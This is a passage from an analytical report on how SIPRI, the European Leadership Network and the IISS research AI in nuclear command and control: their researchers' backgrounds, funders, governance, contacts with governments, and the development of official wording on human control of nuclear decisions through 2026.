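Saltini's career moves add to the overlap between the studies. For the three main uses of AI in NC3, Su and colleagues cite SIPRI's own 2020 report and two works from the ELN and the Institute for Security and Technology. Saltini wrote one of those two works and co-wrote the other, so they are less independent than they appear.

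### How the institutes obtained technical knowledge

SIPRI's 2018 project brought in technical specialists as authors. Of the 14 contributors to the Euro-Atlantic volume, four held posts that involved technical or scientific work:

- Shahar Avin was a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to the survival of humanity.
- Dimitri Scheftelowitsch worked on mathematical optimisation and decisions under uncertainty at TU Dortmund University.
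- Martin Hagström was deputy research director at the Swedish Defence Research Agency.
- Page Stoutland was vice-president for scientific and technical affairs at the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

Scheftelowitsch wrote the chapter that explains autonomous systems from an engineer's point of view. Avin wrote his chapter with S.M. Amadae, who taught politics at the University of Helsinki. The technical contributors could explain how machine learning fails in general, but they had no more access to nuclear warning systems than the political scientists did.

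SIPRI's later nuclear studies have no co-author with a technical post. The October 2025 report thanks external reviewers and SIPRI colleagues, but the only people it thanks by name are Sibylle Bauer, Boulanin, Yuan and Palayer, who all work for SIPRI. An unnamed computer scientist may have read the draft.

Boulanin's programme has looked for technical contacts elsewhere. In 2024 it and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs made a podcast with guests from Google DeepMind, the robot maker Boston Dynamics and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The podcast was about the misuse of civilian AI, so it could have helped the nuclear studies only indirectly.

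The programme has also recruited people who already worked on AI policy. Alexander Blanchard, a senior researcher with a doctorate in political theory, previously held a digital ethics fellowship, named after the British defence ministry's laboratory, at the Alan Turing Institute in London. In 2024 the programme took an intern through the Talos Fellowship, which places people in AI governance work. The intern's topics included tests of whether large AI models increase the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These recruits brought knowledge of ethics and policy, but not experience of building AI systems.

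Two researchers who wrote bibliographies for the ELN asked for more contact with technical specialists. Fayet's *French thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) recommended bringing computer scientists together with nuclear experts, because misunderstandings about AI can lead to wrong conclusions about strategy. Shakirov's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) found a similar divide in Russia, where military authors and international relations scholars only occasionally overlap, and called on governments to include AI practitioners when they discuss the subject.

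It is hard to say how much the researchers' lack of technical training has affected their work. A machine-learning researcher might have caught Chernavskikh and Palayer's error about the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, but a non-specialist might also have caught it by rereading the paper.

### What career records can show

The field is small, and many of its researchers have studied or worked at the same institutions. Saalman, Chernavskikh and Saltini all studied in Monterey and worked at the James Martin Center, and Yuan once directed its East Asian programme. Chernavskikh also worked for the Moscow centre that co-sponsored Saltini's fellowship. Saltini, Fayet and Shakirov belong to the ELN's network of younger specialists, so the ELN chose two of its bibliography authors from its own members. Saltini, Fayet, Shakirov and Su presented the results together at a VCDNP event in March 2024.

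Alexander Bollfrass, who heads the IISS's work on strategy, technology and arms control in Berlin, came from a research centre at ETH Zurich. According to IAI, the Rome institute in the EU consortium, he had earlier worked for the Arms Control Association and held a Stanton fellowship in nuclear security at Harvard. Saalman and Wan also held Stanton fellowships.

A shared education gives these researchers a common vocabulary and makes one another's work easy to find. It may also lead them to look for danger first, because arms control specialists learn to ask how a new weapon could upset a stable situation. But people who already worry about nuclear war are more likely to choose this training, and some of the dangers are real. The records don't show how much each of these factors contributes to the researchers' focus on danger.

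Researchers' careers are even less useful for explaining why they reached a particular conclusion. In 2019 Saalman wrote that China was taking a more offensive nuclear stance. A sceptic could attribute this to her three years at an American defence institute, but could as easily have attributed the opposite conclusion to her doctorate from Beijing. The only real test of her conclusion is whether her Chinese sources support it.

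Fayet's case also shows how unreliable such guesses can be. She used to work for the French defence ministry, yet she wrote that most French officials who work on deterrence treat AI as a "non-subject". She reported a complaint by disarmament activists that a 2018 study of military AI by IFRI, her employer, had ignored nuclear deterrence. She may still have held back other criticisms, but readers cannot tell from her biography what she left out.

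## Funding and governance of the institutes

An American foundation, the German foreign ministry, a bureau of the US State Department and a research centre at a Swedish university paid for most of the SIPRI and ELN research on AI and nuclear weapons. The researchers usually thank their funders in a sentence or two in the study but don't state the amounts, so anyone who wants to know how much an institute depends on a funder also has to look at the institute's accounts.

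### Who paid for each study

The Carnegie Corporation of New York has supported SIPRI since at least 2008, according to the foundation's list of grants, *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI)*. In September 2017 it awarded SIPRI a 30-month grant to study machine learning, autonomy and strategic stability, which paid for regional workshops and four publications. In September 2024 it awarded a 24-month grant to study how AI in conventional forces could create unintended pressure to use nuclear weapons. This grant probably paid for Chernavskikh and Palayer's June 2025 paper on the same subject. SIPRI also held a workshop on the subject in Stockholm that September, during the grant period.

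Germany's Federal Foreign Office funded SIPRI's September 2024 paper on where nuclear-armed states might use recent AI. It also funded the research, workshops and publications behind the October 2025 report by Su and colleagues. Saalman thanks the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University for supporting the publication of her February 2026 survey, and the Foreign Office for supporting related research. Uppsala is a state university, so the centre's support may also be public money.

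The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance funded the project for which Saltini wrote the ELN's 2023 report on the P5. The United States was therefore both the funder and one of the five countries studied.

The same bureau had already sponsored a study of AI in NC3 by the Institute for Security and Technology, the American non-profit that Saltini later advised. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) drew on conversations with scientists, engineers, policymakers and academics in the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington, and on a tabletop exercise. Sandia National Laboratory, which helps to design American nuclear weapons, assisted with the study. The players in the exercise had more confidence in human advisers than in AI tools, much as the ELN's players did that year.

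Wehsener and colleagues saw considerable obstacles to a full arms control regime for AI and suggested confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, common standards and training for policymakers. Saltini also favoured talks on human control, but wanted the P5 to go further and quickly agree a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into their nuclear command systems.

| Study | Funder | What the funder supported |
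|---|---|---|
| SIPRI's three volumes and final report, 2019–2020 | Carnegie Corporation of New York | A 30-month project from September 2017 |
| Wehsener and colleagues, February 2023 (American) | US State Department, arms control bureau | The whole study |
| Saltini, November 2023 (ELN) | The same US bureau | The ELN's project on AI and strategic stability |
| Chernavskikh, September 2024 (SIPRI) | German Federal Foreign Office | The project |
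| Chernavskikh and Palayer, June 2025 (SIPRI) | Probably the Carnegie Corporation | A 24-month project from September 2024 |
| Su and colleagues, October 2025 (SIPRI) | German Federal Foreign Office | Research, workshops and publications |
| Saalman, February 2026 (SIPRI) | Alva Myrdal Centre; German Federal Foreign Office | Publication; related research |
| Firebreaks, in progress (ELN and American partners) | Carnegie Corporation of New York | The project |

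The cost of each of these studies is hard to determine. An undated SIPRI donor list records $520,800 from the Carnegie Corporation. The list is probably for 2017, since the Swedish core grant on it is smaller than the one SIPRI has received since 2018. Carnegie also gave SIPRI a grant that year to study nuclear smuggling around the Black Sea, so the AI project probably received only part of the money.

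The German contributions are also hard to separate by subject. In 2023 the Federal Foreign Office gave SIPRI about SEK 4.3 million (roughly $400,000). The ministry also supports SIPRI's work on missile technology in the commercial space industry, and the list does not show how much went to each subject.

### SIPRI's income

SIPRI had an operating income of SEK 112.6 million in 2025, or $11 million to $12 million. A quarter of that was the core grant from the Swedish parliament, and 70% was money for external projects. The accounts in SIPRI's *Annual Report for 2024* break down the project money by type of funder.

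| Source of SIPRI's income, 2024 | SEK million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish core grant | 28.4 | 27% |
| Projects: Swedish government agencies | 19.0 | 18% |
| Projects: other governments | 22.4 | 21% |
| Projects: private research foundations | 7.8 | 8% |
| Projects: UN and other international organisations | 6.9 | 7% |
| Projects: European Union | 5.9 | 6% |
| Projects: other funders | 9.8 | 9% |
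| Royalties, other income and capitalised work | 4.3 | 4% |

The last row consists mostly of SIPRI's own work on its databases, which it records as an asset but which nobody paid for. Governments supplied about two thirds of the total, and the Swedish state alone supplied 45%. Private foundations matter much less to SIPRI as a whole than to its work on AI and nuclear weapons, which began with funding from a foundation.

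The core grant has stayed at SEK 28.4 million a year since 2018, although prices and SIPRI's other income have risen. Its share of SIPRI's income fell from 31% in 2020 to 25% in 2025. The Swedish foreign ministry also pays a "strategic" grant, which has varied. Openaid's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) 2021-22*, an entry in Sweden's public database of aid spending, classes it as additional core support and records SEK 31 million for 2021 and SEK 32.5 million for 2022. The ministry then cut it to SEK 20 million in 2023 and SEK 15 million in 2024.

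SIPRI lost SEK 4.6 million in 2023 and SEK 6 million in 2024. The second loss halved its reserves, to about SEK 6.1 million. SIPRI reduced its staff, reviewed its supplier contracts and set up a unit to help researchers win grants. In 2025 the Swedish government authorised an additional SEK 14 million, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Government to increase support to peace and security research* (2025). SIPRI ended that year with a surplus of SEK 1.8 million.

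These figures show how exposed SIPRI is to Swedish government decisions, which can put an institute in difficulty even when the government does not intend to influence its work. Between 2022 and 2024 the ministry cut SEK 17.5 million a year from SIPRI's funding, about a sixth of the institute's income. Nothing in the record suggests that the ministry objected to any research, and SIPRI itself refers to "economic challenges that influence public sector priorities".

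### Core grants and project grants

A core grant funds an institute's general running, and the institute decides how to spend it within its statutes. In principle, a researcher paid from a core grant can take up a new question or drop an unproductive project without asking the funder. A project grant pays for agreed work over a fixed period, and the researcher can reach any conclusion but usually cannot change the subject.

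SIPRI treats a conditional grant as a debt until it has spent the money on the agreed purpose, and must repay the grant if it does not meet the conditions. At the end of 2023 it held SEK 11.6 million in unused grants of this kind.

Carnegie's 2024 grant to SIPRI shows how much a funder and an institute may settle in advance. The foundation's listing specifies the technology (AI in conventional forces), the danger (unintended escalation to nuclear war) and the product (a "menu of measures" for reducing the risk), but not which measures to include. SIPRI presumably proposed much of this itself, because researchers normally write the application. But they write it with a particular funder in mind, and an idea that no funder likes may never become a project. Carnegie also labelled the grant "one time funding", so the team could not count on a second one.

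According to SIPRI's *Annual Report 2023*, its core grant covers the salaries of people who do not work on projects, including parts of the operations, personnel and director's offices. This limits researchers' freedom, because they have to find most of their own funding. SIPRI submitted 56 grant applications in 2022 and 114 in 2024. When SIPRI compiled its annual report for 2024, funders had approved 41 of that year's applications and rejected 31, and the rest were pending. The department that covers weapons and AI submitted 47 of the 2024 applications, and 18 of those succeeded.

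Grants may also help explain SIPRI's four-year gap between studies of AI and nuclear weapons. Its first Carnegie grant ran out around March 2020, and German money paid for the next study in 2024. The dates are consistent with the German ministry having started the new work, or with SIPRI having looked for funding because language models had revived its interest.

Project grants help an institute's independence in one way, because they come from many sources. In 2023 SIPRI had more than 30 donors, including the Dutch, British, Swiss and Norwegian governments. Losing any one of their grants would have hurt it much less than losing the core grant. Core money gives researchers more day-to-day freedom but makes the institute more dependent on a single government.

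### The ELN's funders

The European Leadership Network's *Current Funders* lists nine organisations. Three are the foreign ministries of Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom. The other six are foundations and non-profits: the Carnegie Corporation, the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust, Longview Philanthropy, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Open Society Foundations and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. The list does not include the US State Department, which supported the 2023 study. Past funders include the Finnish and Irish foreign ministries and several German political foundations.

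The ELN does not give amounts beside these names, so readers cannot tell from the page whether it relies on one or two of these funders. The page also does not separate core grants from project grants.

SIPRI and the ELN share several funders. The Carnegie Corporation and the German Federal Foreign Office, which between them paid for most of SIPRI's work on AI and nuclear weapons, also fund the ELN. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, another of the ELN's funders, gave SIPRI SEK 4.6 million in 2023. An institute whose proposal was rejected by one of these funders would have few others to approach, especially since only a handful of foundations support nuclear policy research.

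### Donations to the IISS

The IISS has a different mix of funders, including companies, governments and members. Some of the companies and governments have a stake in nuclear weapons. *No such thing as a free donation*, a survey of 45 think tanks by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas of Sciences Po in Paris, found that the IISS had disclosed donations for 2018 worth between $732,000 and $1,079,000 from ten organisations involved in nuclear weapons. The total is a range probably because the IISS listed its donors by size of donation, in bands, instead of publishing exact sums.

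The sum is large compared with the cost of a policy paper, but probably small compared with the institute's budget. SIPRI's income in 2024 was about $130,000 for each of its 76 employees. If the IISS had a similar income for each of its 163 employees, it would receive about $21 million a year, and the donations would be 3% to 5% of that. This estimate is rough because it compares 2018 donations with 2024 staff numbers, and because the IISS also runs large, expensive conferences. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, a British pressure group that reported the survey with alarm, also relayed the researchers' caution that such donations could be a small fraction of a think tank's overall funding.

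Egeland and Pelopidas count governments with nuclear deterrence strategies as interested parties, along with the companies that build the weapons. By that standard SIPRI and the ELN also take money from interested parties, including the British and American governments. Their survey found that effectively all 45 think tanks did so. The IISS differs from the other two in taking money from large arms manufacturers. SIPRI's 2023 donor list and the ELN's list of current funders include none.

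SIPRI has a few donors close to military or nuclear work. Its 2023 donors included the Australian defence department, Taiwan's defence ministry and a division of the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation that manages laboratories for the US Department of Energy. The three together gave about SEK 1.3 million, or around 1% of SIPRI's income.

### Who appoints the boards and what they decide

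The Swedish state has more formal power over SIPRI than any government has over the two London institutes. SIPRI's statutes base its purpose on funding guidelines that parliament approved, and the government appoints the institute's two auditors. One is a chartered accountant from a private firm. The other, whose term runs from 2024 to 2028, is an official of the foreign ministry, which pays SIPRI's strategic grant. The auditors examine SIPRI's spending and have no say in what its researchers write.

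The government's role in choosing SIPRI's director is less clear. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute*, the government appoints the director and chose the German economist Tilman Brück in 2012. But when Brück left in June 2014, SIPRI's governing board named an interim director. The director is mainly responsible for the institute's programme of work, so whoever makes the appointment can influence SIPRI's direction for years. Karim Haggag has held the post since September 2025.

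SIPRI's governing board had eight members in February 2026. Stefan Löfven has chaired it since 2022, the year after he stepped down as Swedish prime minister. The other seven come from Egypt, France, Ghana, India, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They include Patricia Lewis, who led Chatham House's 2014 study of nuclear near misses, and Jessica Tuchman Mathews, a former president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank separate from the Carnegie Corporation.

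Four of the eight members of SIPRI's board come from nuclear-armed states, but none comes from China, Russia or Pakistan. The board's makeup has limited direct effect on the AI studies, because it met only twice in 2024, for two days each time, which left little time to go through research papers. SIPRI's reports also carry a notice that the board is not responsible for the views in them. A board can still influence research through its decisions about budgets and priorities, but that influence is hard to detect in any single publication.

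English charity law makes the trustees of the IISS and the ELN responsible for their charity's money and requires them to act only in its interests. Each charity's constitution sets out how it chooses its trustees. Donors have no legal right to direct the trustees, although trustees who need next year's grant have a reason to keep a large donor content. English law is stricter than the Swedish arrangement in that it does not allow a charity's purpose to be carrying out a government's policy.

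The ELN's trustees legally control it, and members of the network, such as former defence ministers, do not approve its reports. The disclaimer on Saltini's 2023 study serves the same purpose as the notice in SIPRI's reports. Members can still have informal influence because they speak at meetings, sign group statements and know the officials whom the staff hope to reach.

### What the institutes disclose

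SIPRI publishes more about its funding than the ELN does. Its lists give the sum from each donor, and the older ones include small payments, such as £250 from Chatham House in 2019. The 2023 list combines some donors, and SIPRI warns that grants may cover several years and include money for subcontractors, so the total does not match its income for the year. No list since 2019 shows every grant separately.

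The lists have also become less informative about the purpose of grants. In 2014 SIPRI named the programme that each grant supported, but the lists for 2019, 2020 and 2023 give only the donor and the amount. For example, they record nearly SEK 1 million from the Chinese embassy in 2019 and about SEK 1.4 million in 2020, without stating what the money was for. The Carnegie Corporation paid for Saalman's 2019 volume on East Asia, so the embassy's money may have had no connection with it, but the lists are not detailed enough to confirm this.

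| | SIPRI | ELN | IISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names its donors | Yes | Yes | Disclosed donors for 2018 |
| Gives amounts | Yes, by donor | Not on its funders page | Probably in bands for 2018 |
| Shows what each donor paid for | By programme in 2014, not in recent lists | Not on its funders page | Unclear |
| Names the funder of its AI and nuclear studies | Yes | Yes, for the 2023 study | No comparable study |

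SIPRI and the ELN named the funders of the studies in which they discuss AI and nuclear weapons, which is better than common practice. A 2021 article in the online magazine Responsible Statecraft found that most think tanks that disclose their funders do not show which programmes the money supports, and seldom give details for a project or report. *Nuclear Weapons Stakeholders Threaten Independent Analysis*, by Egeland and Pelopidas, calls for more transparency about funding as a first step. Their own programme at Sciences Po refuses money from interested parties.

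Funders' records fill some of the gaps. The Carnegie Corporation lists the purpose, date and length of each grant to SIPRI but not the amount, while SIPRI lists the amount but not the purpose. Sweden's aid database records what the government paid each year. Together, these sources still do not show what the 2018–2020 project cost or how much Germany has spent on SIPRI's study of AI and nuclear weapons. SIPRI could answer both questions by adding columns to its donor list for the project and the years it covers.

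SIPRI also refuses funding from any source that seeks to interfere with or influence the outcomes of its research, and it checks donors under an ethical due diligence policy. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't address donors' influence over which topics get studied. A ministry that pays for a study of AI in nuclear command, but would not have paid for a study of its country's reliance on American nuclear weapons, has not interfered with any outcome. The rule also depends on SIPRI's own judgement of a donor's intentions, and outsiders rarely see the offers that an institute has turned down.

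## Contacts with governments and the wording of official statements

The institutes' researchers also meet the officials whose policies they study, at public panels, closed workshops and private briefings. Organisers usually publish the date, hosts and subject of a meeting, and sometimes the speakers, but rarely what the officials said.

### Briefings, dialogues and side events

On 21 March 2024 the VCDNP and the ELN held a public event on Saltini's P5 study, in person and online. The VCDNP's summary, *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), includes several proposals to governments. Saltini wanted her proposed moratorium to last until states had agreed and tested a framework for assessing the risks. Fei Su pointed out that nobody had benchmarks for how much AI in nuclear command is acceptable, or for which developments a rival might see as escalation. Oleg Shakirov suggested that the P5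 write a glossary of AI terms.

Neither this summary nor the shorter account by the European Leadership Network names any official in the audience, so the two texts are good evidence of what the researchers proposed but not of which officials, if any, heard it.

Saltini also had more direct contacts. According to her biography from her time at the European Leadership Network, she routinely briefed high-level officials from foreign ministries, NATO, the EU's diplomatic service and delegations to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. She also spoke at the preparatory meetings for reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The biography gives no dates or subjects for individual briefings, and people write such texts to present themselves well.

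SIPRI's contacts in 2026 are easier to date.

| Date | Meeting | Governments and official bodies involved | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | Briefing in Stockholm | A delegation of policymakers and experts | Nuclear escalation that crosses several domains, such as space |
| 4–5 February | REAIM summit in Spain | Participating states | Responsible military AI |
| 9–10 September | Closed dialogue in Stockholm | Defence and foreign ministries, NATO, a UN research institute | How states and companies can build the law of war into military AI |
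| 14 October | Side event at the UN in New York | Sweden (co-host), UN disarmament office | Military AI and nuclear escalation |
| 15 October | Side event at the UN | Netherlands (co-host), Finland | Outer space and nuclear weapons |
| 19 October | Side event at the UN | Germany (partner) | The military AI industry and the law of war |

The September dialogue brought together officials, companies and academics. According to SIPRI (2026), they compared how governments and companies deal with each other when designing and buying military AI. The project behind the dialogue will produce recommendations for states. The project is evidence of SIPRI's access to ministries, but its subject is the law of war, so it is not evidence of discussions about nuclear command.

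The event on 14 October was closest in subject to the institutes' nuclear studies. SIPRI (2026) reports that an official of the Swedish foreign ministry opened it and that Wan moderated. Chernavskikh spoke alongside a scientist from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group, and the head of the weapons of mass destruction branch of the UN's disarmament office. They discussed which uses of AI matter most for nuclear escalation and whether those uses require new measures.

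Outside organisations usually need a national mission to get a room at UN headquarters, so co-hosting is partly practical, but it still gives the mission some say over the event. Sweden, the Netherlands and Germany also fund SIPRI.

The institute also works with organisations outside the West. On 3–4 February it held a closed workshop in Beijing on space and strategic stability with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (SIPRI, 2026). The participants came from China, the United States, Britain and four other countries.

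### The official wording from 2022 to 2024

Much of the official language on human control goes back to one sentence in a working paper that Britain, France and the United States submitted to the NPT review conference on 29 July 2022. In that sentence they promised to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. They also promised procedures that would give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis.

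SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (March 2025) gives the best account of what happened to this sentence. On 16 February 2023 the US State Department published a draft declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which contained the same words about human control. In November it opened the declaration for other states to endorse, with the nuclear sentence removed. Under Secretary of State Bonnie Jenkins indicated at the launch that, after consultations with allies, the subject of AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the revised declaration.

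The sentence appeared again in the Blueprint for Action, which states adopted at the second REAIM summit on 9–10 September 2024. (SIPRI's main text puts the summit in November, but its endnotes give the September dates.) More than 60 countries endorsed the non-binding Blueprint, including four nuclear-armed states (Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States). China attended the summit but did not endorse the text.

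American officials had meanwhile been pressing China and Russia to make the same commitment. Russia was reportedly reluctant to negotiate a joint P5 statement. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and stressed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons".

That wording is narrower than the sentence of 2022, because it leaves out the actions that inform a decision.

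### SIPRI's proposals of March 2025

In their March 2025 paper, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan found no framework that dealt only with AI and nuclear weapons. They therefore looked at general agreements on military AI and sorted their measures into four groups: raising awareness, assigning responsibility, making systems safe and protecting them from attack. They then asked which measures would work for nuclear forces.

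Many AI governance measures from other fields would work poorly for nuclear systems. States cannot open the data behind their nuclear systems to foreign auditors, partly because the NPT forbids them to help others acquire nuclear weapons. Verification is even harder, because adding AI to a weapon need not change anything an inspector could see or measure from outside.

The three researchers also suggested why the "human in the loop" is popular. The idea addresses the risk that a state might use nuclear weapons by mistake, and nuclear-armed states can accept it without changing their arsenals or strategies. This convincingly explains why the official texts repeat the idea and seldom go beyond it.

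SIPRI researchers proposed a two-tier approach. All nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over decisions on nuclear use, then identify the nuclear systems in which AI worries them most and agree on technical limits for those systems. The researchers thought that officials and outside experts might need to talk informally before governments could negotiate. SIPRI runs such meetings and would benefit if governments took this advice, but the researchers' reasons hold regardless of that interest: P5 talks have stalled since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and four nuclear-armed states are outside the NPT.

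### The 2025 vote on AI in nuclear command

In autumn 2025 Mexico put forward the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other main sponsors. The First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved it on 31 October. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) records how each state voted.

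| Vote | Number | States |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 115 | Mexico, Austria, Ireland, Malta, Cyprus, Switzerland, Australia, Brazil and others |
| Against | 8 | United States, United Kingdom, France, Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi |
| Abstained | 44 | Sweden, Germany and the other 27 NATO members without nuclear weapons; China, India, Pakistan; Japan, South Korea, Ukraine and others |

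The four European Union members outside NATO voted for the resolution, France voted against it, and the other EU members abstained. Australia voted in favour despite its alliance with the United States.

States also voted separately on the paragraph putting the subject on the following year's agenda. Belgium, Canada and Japan supported it, while Sweden and Germany abstained again. Britain, France, Russia and the United States opposed even this step.

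The full Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/23, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Central African Republic had joined the opponents. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. The text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, also mentions common understandings and confidence-building measures as ways to maintain that control.

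Britain, France and the United States thus opposed a call for human control three years after promising it themselves. Two differences in wording may help to explain this. The resolution covers whole command systems, while the 2022 sentence covers critical actions, and the resolution also ties human control to the elimination of nuclear weapons.

The United States also had a broader objection. On the same day, it voted against a general resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted by 167 votes to 5. The American delegation had supported a similar text in 2024, which the First Committee approved by 165 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the delegation's explanation that the new resolution could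 lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology. Britain and France did not oppose the general resolution, so their objection was probably to the nuclear text in particular.

The disarmament campaigners at Reaching Critical Will, in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, saw "grave danger" in the decision of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies to oppose the nuclear resolution or abstain. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, thought the resolution had established an important platform for further talks even though no nuclear-armed state supported it. The vote shows how much the apparent consensus on human control depends on who drafts the wording.

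### Official statements in 2026

The third REAIM summit met in Spain on 4–5 February 2026. Its outcome document urges states to strengthen their links with industry when they put principles of responsible use into practice, according to *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), a SIPRI essay by Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun. This recommendation concerns military AI in general and does not add to the earlier sentence on nuclear decisions.

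The NPT's members had less success. The three Western nuclear powers had presented their promise at the treaty's 2022 review conference. The 2026 conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

In June, states and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes this as the first such meeting under UN auspices. The general resolution of 2025 had mandated the meeting and, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, had asked that office to write a factual summary for the First Committee.

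China and the United States have held separate talks on AI. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington on 24 September. In SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026), Saalman and Su describe a planned hotline for reporting AI incidents and a November deadline for technical talks. Neither measure is specific to nuclear weapons.

India made its position clearer on 19 October, when the member of parliament Manish Tewari told the First Committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", as News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports. A year earlier, Su and colleagues had counted India among the states without a clear official stance. Like Biden and Xi, Tewari spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons, so his principle would not stop India from using AI for warning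 or advice. He did acknowledge that AI in nuclear command raises "real questions".

On 30 October the First Committee adopted a resolution that mandates structured dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. States have not yet agreed what they want from these dialogues, and SIPRI expects them to discuss that question there. The United States may not be an enthusiastic participant. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the United States told the committee in October that the UN was the wrong place to debate superintelligence in the military domain. The next REAIM summit is due to take place in Nairobi in April 2027.

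### Publications set against the official texts

The table below lists the SIPRI and ELN publications next to these statements. "Alongside" means in the same month, except in the first row, where it means only in the same year.

| Official text | What people must control | Published before | Alongside | Next to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, July 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | SIPRI's volumes and final report, 2019–2020 | An ELN review of Chinese writing, 2022 | Saltini, November 2023 |
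| US declaration, November 2023 | Nuclear line removed | The same, and the ELN review | Saltini, November 2023 | Chernavskikh, September 2024 |
| REAIM Blueprint, September 2024 | Same as 2022 | Saltini, 2023 | Chernavskikh, September 2024 | Saltini, February 2025 |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Chernavskikh, September 2024 | None | Saltini, February 2025 |
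| Resolution 80/23, October–December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | SIPRI, March 2025; Chernavskikh and Palayer, June 2025 | Su and colleagues, October 2025 | Saalman, February 2026 |
| REAIM outcome, February 2026 | Passage on industry, not nuclear decisions | Su and colleagues, October 2025 | Saalman, February 2026; SIPRI's report on buying military AI | SIPRI's September dialogue |
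| First Committee resolution, October 2026 | Sets up dialogues on military AI | All of the above | SIPRI's side events | SIPRI's essay on industry, November 2026 |

The passages on human control that SIPRI and the UN quote from these texts cite no institute. Declarations and resolutions rarely cite research, so the lack of citations is weak evidence that the drafters ignored the institutes' work. The official texts do refer to one another. The General Assembly's 2024 resolution on military AI drew on the outcome of that year's REAIM summit, and the summit's Blueprint had copied its sentence on nuclear weapons from the 2022 working paper.

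The institutes often cite governments. SIPRI's March 2025 paper, for example, has 71 endnotes, many of them to government texts. The institutes clearly follow official language closely, but it is harder to establish whether officials follow the institutes' work.

### Why the order of events proves little

Nearly every official text in the table has a publication close to it in date, partly because the institutes published so often. SIPRI and the ELN published seven studies on the subject between November 2023 and February 2026, at intervals of 10, 5, 1, 3, 4 and 4 months. A date picked at random from that period would be, on average, about a month and a half from the nearest study. The Blueprint and Chernavskikh's paper both appeared in September 2024, but this needs no special explanation.

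Publication dates are also a poor guide to when ideas reached people. SIPRI published its first volume a year after the Stockholm workshop, but participants could have passed on what they heard the next day. A report that came out a month after a statement may likewise have influenced it through an earlier draft or a briefing. Officials usually negotiate a text for months before releasing it, so a report that came out a month before the release may have been too late to matter.

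Governments can also influence institutes. Researchers interview officials, read their speeches and choose subjects that ministries are discussing. Saltini based her account of the United States on public documents, including official ones, so some agreement between her report and American policy was inevitable. The State Department bureau that funded her study later, under a new name, kept the list of states endorsing the American declaration. Ideas could have passed between the bureau and the ELN in either direction, or the bureau could have paid for research on a subject it was already working on.

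Both sides may also have drawn on older sources. The idea that people must take the final decision dates from the Cold War, and Stoutland described it as a common American view three years before the working paper. The phrase "confidence-building measures", which appears in the 2025 resolution and in reports by several institutes, is also decades old. Such shared wording is stronger evidence of a common professional background than of one text borrowing from another.

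It is hard to tell whether Saalman's reporting prompted India's statement. She reported in February 2026 that Indian envoys to the UN had refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with her, and eight months later India stated a position in public. Her report might have embarrassed the Indian government into speaking. But resolution 80/23, on which India had abstained, put the subject on the First Committee's agenda for that session, and any delegation might have felt obliged to say something about it.

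An institute may influence an official statement that does not cite it. Blanchard and Bruun argue in their essay on industry that formal control over decisions does not guarantee independent decisions, because officials also need enough knowledge to judge what companies tell them. The same applies to what research institutes tell them. An official who attends a workshop may adopt its framing of the problem and later draft a sentence based on it without remembering the source.

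Proposals that governments did not adopt are somewhat more informative. Saltini called for a moratorium in 2023 and again in Vienna in 2024, but the official texts did not go beyond human control. This suggests the ELN could not get such a demanding measure adopted, though it may have helped keep the subject on officials' agendas.

The American declaration is better evidence than any of these comparisons, because the State Department published both a draft and a final text, and an official explained why they differed. She described influence from allied governments.

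## Whether funders and government ties changed the work

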